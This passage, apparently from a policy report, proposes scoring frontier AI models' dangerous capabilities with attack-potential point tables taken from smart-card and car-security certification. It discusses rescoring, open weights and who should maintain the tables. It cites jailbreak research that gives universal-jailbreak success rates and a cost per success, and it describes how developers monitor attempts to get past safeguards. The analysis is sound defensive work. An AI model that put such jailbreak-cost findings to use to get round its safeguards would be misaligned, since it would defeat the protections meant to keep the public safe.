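With frozen tools, a laboratory can repeat the test every month and always get 27. This makes models from different years easy to compare, but the score doesn't reflect what current attackers can do. A laboratory could publish the frozen score next to a current one, much as safe makers can add the T2 mark to a grade.

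The panel in this example meets in months 3, 6 and 9. In month 9 it adds the new tool to the list that testers must try, and the score falls to 14, but by then the model has been below the limit for two months. The panel could respond faster if it also rescored models after important events. Breier and Hou, for instance, reopen a decision about a car part when somebody publishes an attack on the same family of components. If the panel had to rescore within a month of any major new tool, safeguards would start by month 8. Even then, the panel could not list a tool that criminals keep secret.

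An expiry date works even if nobody notices the tool. After 12 months, the developer has to retest with current methods or add the safeguards. If no better tool had appeared, the developer would have paid for a test that gave the same score of 27. The larger danger is that somebody postpones the date, as the payment council did for terminals. A one-year extension would leave the model without the required safeguards until month 24, 17 months after the tool appeared.

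The comparison needs a reference model. Suppose it is an older model with public weights. At the new model's release, the best method for the older one scores

(5 + 5 + 0 + 3 + 2) + (6 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 0) = 29

A gap of ten points then corresponds to the limit of 19, so the rule is that a new model crosses the threshold if it scores at least ten points below the older one. At release the gap is two. The tool also makes the older model easier to use, and its score falls to

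(3 + 5 + 0 + 3 + 0) + (4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0) = 19

The gap is now 19 − 14 = 5 points, so the new model still doesn't cross the threshold, even though the criminal group could get the capability from either model. If the older model were too weak to use the tool, its score would stay at 29, the gap would be 15, and the rule would trigger safeguards at the next comparison. The comparison therefore measures how much the new model adds to an existing danger but not whether that danger is acceptable.

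A regulator could reasonably combine these rules. Regular revisions and rescoring after major events would allow the fastest response, and an expiry date would be a backstop in case the panel missed something. The comparison with an older model takes little enough work to help decide which models to rescore first, but the regulator shouldn't use it to cancel a threshold that a model has crossed.

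### If AI supplies the expertise

The table gives points for human expertise, but attackers can increasingly get expertise from an AI model instead. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that one could argue attacker knowledge is no longer an obstacle worth considering, and suggests that the resources an attack requires may matter more. After the tool appears in the example, expertise accounts for seven of the 14 points. If an AI assistant let a proficient person find the method and a layman repeat it, the score would fall to nine.

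The best reply is to score only the skill a person still needs when using the best available AI systems, including the model under test. The score then correctly falls as assistants improve. Attackers will probably still need some skill. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and critical infrastructure, concludes that AI lowers the expertise they need, but that they still have to reach the target, check results and exercise judgement.

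The leaderboard tests show that expertise can greatly raise an attacker's success rate while saving little money. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 among 1,000 random combinations of techniques (about 6%), and 385 among 500 combinations that experts had guided (77%). But the random search cost only about $58 per success, so an attacker could do without the expert at little expense. A table that gave five points for expertise in such a case would greatly overstate the difficulty. Testers should therefore also score the automated route and use whichever total is lower.

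Certification experts are only beginning to deal with this. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long a software attack takes, and the 2026 Common Criteria conference held a panel, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, that covered how AI affects attack potential calculations.

### If sharing makes repetition almost free

As with smart cards, a total can hide how easy an attack is to repeat. Consider a method that takes experts in several fields more than a month, with fine-tuning access, $300,000 and confidential data. A proficient person with access to the same service can then repeat it within an hour for less than $1,000. The score is

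(5 + 7 + 2 + 5 + 4) + (0 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0) = 23 + 4 = 27

This equals the model's score at release, although the method is much easier to repeat.

Payment terminals already have a remedy, which is a separate minimum for exploitation. The attacker description above gives eight exploitation points, so the AI rule could become

I + X ≤ 19 or X ≤ 8

where I is the identification subtotal and X is the exploitation subtotal. At release, the model in the main example has ten exploitation points and still doesn't cross. With the expensive method it would cross immediately.

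The drawback is that this rule can trigger safeguards when only a few rich teams could have found the method. A developer could instead prepare the safeguards and switch them on when a script leaks, but it might not notice the leak. If the possible harm is severe enough, it is better to add safeguards too early than too late.

### If success is a matter of degree

An attacker either has a card's secret key or doesn't, but a model may complete an intrusion once in 20 attempts or get only halfway. Without a rule for such cases, testers could choose the success rate that gives the score they want.

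PSA Certified has a rule for attacks that depend on chance, such as guessing a password. Evaluators count the time needed for a 50/50 chance of success. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does something similar for attacks on language models by measuring the average computing that an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for an overall chance q is

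k = log(1 − q) ÷ log(1 − p)

In the example, each attempt with the new tool has a 5% chance of success and costs $60. A 50% chance of at least one success takes 14 attempts, which gives the follower's cost of $840. A 90% chance would take 45 attempts and cost $2,700. That would add two exploitation points and raise the total from 14 to 16, but the model would still cross the threshold. If the score were closer to the limit, the choice of q could change the result, so the threshold has to specify q in advance.

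The score also needs a rule for partial success. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's rules for payment terminals and similar equipment, an attack is complete only when the attacker reaches something the product is meant to protect, so breaking a single security function isn't enough. If an AI threshold likewise required the model to carry out the whole intrusion, it would miss a model that does the nine hardest steps and leaves an easy tenth to a person. It is better to let the person help and score that person's time and skill.

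### If an easy attack does little harm

A low score does not mean that people will cause serious harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) examined models as assistants for cyberattacks and rated the risk as only moderate. The models usually complied with requests and were moderately accurate, but they gave attackers limited advantages and had limited potential for impact.

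This is a good reason to keep effort and harm apart. In the car industry, analysts rate the impact of an attack separately and then combine the two ratings. One of the standard's example formulas is

R = 1 + I × F

where R is the risk, I here stands for impact and F for how feasible the attack is. If the impact is zero, the risk stays at its lowest value however easy the attack becomes. In an AI threshold, the choice of capability has to do this job. Before anyone scores effort, the regulator should explain how the capability could lead to serious harm and what would still stand in the way. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives a useful list for this, including the attacker's existing abilities, the obstacle that the model removes, the physical constraints that remain, and whether the same ability also helps defenders.

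Effort still affects how much harm to expect, because it limits how many people will try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) combines estimates of how much time an attack takes and how much time people are willing to spend on one. Suppose 100 people would spend a week on an attack but only five would spend three months. If a new tool cuts the time from three months to a week, the number of possible attackers rises from five to 100, although each attack does the same damage. Nobody can count such people accurately, but an effort score would make part of the estimate measurable.

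### Hosted models and released weights

A developer who hosts a model can rescore it and restrict access when the score falls. Clymer and colleagues describe such a process for safeguards. Testers keep looking for weaknesses after release, including on social media and black markets. They convert the hours it takes to get past the safeguards into an estimate of risk. The developer must repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access before the risk exceeds a set limit.

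The team assumes that the developer can do this within a month, which is only a placeholder figure. A warning system based on gradual trends would fail if a tool removed 13 points in a day. Clymer and colleagues allow for sudden failure by also estimating the risk over the next month if the safeguards stopped working altogether. A developer using effort scores should do the same, and have the stronger safeguards ready before the model reaches the limit.

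A developer has no such second chance after releasing a model's weights. O'Donoghue makes a similar comparison between connected devices, which manufacturers often patch regularly, and smart cards, which are often hard or impossible to update.

The score is also lower from the start. If the developer in the example had published the weights, attackers would not need its fine-tuning service. That removes two points in each phase, so the release score would be 23 instead of 27. The new tool would then lower it by nine points, to the same 14. To stay above 19 after that fall, the model would have needed at least 29 points at release. In general, a developer should publish the weights only if

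S − D > L

where S is the score at release with free access to the weights, D is the largest fall to expect for as long as people might use the model, and L is the limit.

Nobody knows D, because researchers have not measured how quickly elicitation gets easier for an unchanged model. If a model's most dangerous uses would be catastrophic, it is cautious to assume that its score will eventually fall close to zero. For less severe harms, comparing the model with those already in circulation is more useful than it would be for a hosted model. If a public model already scores 19, withholding a new one with a similar score would protect few people, but publishing one that scores 14 would permanently make the attack easier for everybody.

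Hosting is also safer only while the weights remain secret. If a thief publishes them, the model loses any points for access, and the developer can no longer respond. Developers should calculate a hosted model's score with and without the access points to see how much of it depends on preventing theft.

### Who could keep the tables

Someone would have to maintain the list of tools, the points and the limit, and these need not change at the same speed.

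The list of tools needs the most frequent review. If the cost of a task halves every three months, as measurements for successive new models roughly suggest, a score is too high by a factor of two after three months and by a factor of 16 after a year. Most of the money bands in the table span a factor of 10 or 20, so reviewing prices every three months would usually be enough, except for scores near a boundary. For an unchanged model, the main danger is a sudden improvement in public tools, which calls for rescoring within weeks, whatever the schedule.

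The limit needs a yearly review, since attackers' budgets and skills change. The points can stay the same for longer, as they have for smart cards, but reviewing them yearly would be reasonable for AI at first, because nobody has tested them.

An international standards committee could agree on the method but would probably be too slow to maintain the list. A smaller expert group is better suited to that. GlobalPlatform, an industry association that sets standards for secure chips and devices, has such a group. Its members include developers, laboratories and certification bodies, and it invites national authorities. Each member organisation can send at most two people, who must have suitable expertise and sign a confidentiality agreement. The group gives laboratories guidance, but each assessor has to work independently.

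AI developers would have to take part because they know their models best, but they gain from high scores and shouldn't control the result. The same conflict of interest makes the Frontier Model Forum a poor choice to make the final decision, although it recognises that companies have to update their threat models regularly. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could decide which tools testers must use, after hearing from companies and outside researchers. A nonprofit could move faster, as Timm and colleagues plan to do with their leaderboard, but it couldn't compel a developer to provide a model without safeguards.

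A detailed list of the best elicitation methods would also help attackers. The group could publish the list's date and version, the points for each factor and the final scores, but share the working methods only with approved testers. Outsiders would then find it harder to spot mistakes, as they did with the unpublished evaluation of British payment terminals. Approved laboratories with no stake in the result should therefore be able to see the methods and challenge a score.

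Before any law depends on a single point in the score, several laboratories should score the same public model without seeing each other's results. ISO/IEC 25959's editors are considering a similar trial of their table on a model product. If laboratories' totals for one AI model ranged from 14 to 27, as the example's did over seven months, which side of a limit of 19 the model fell on would depend as much on the choice of laboratory as on the model's danger.
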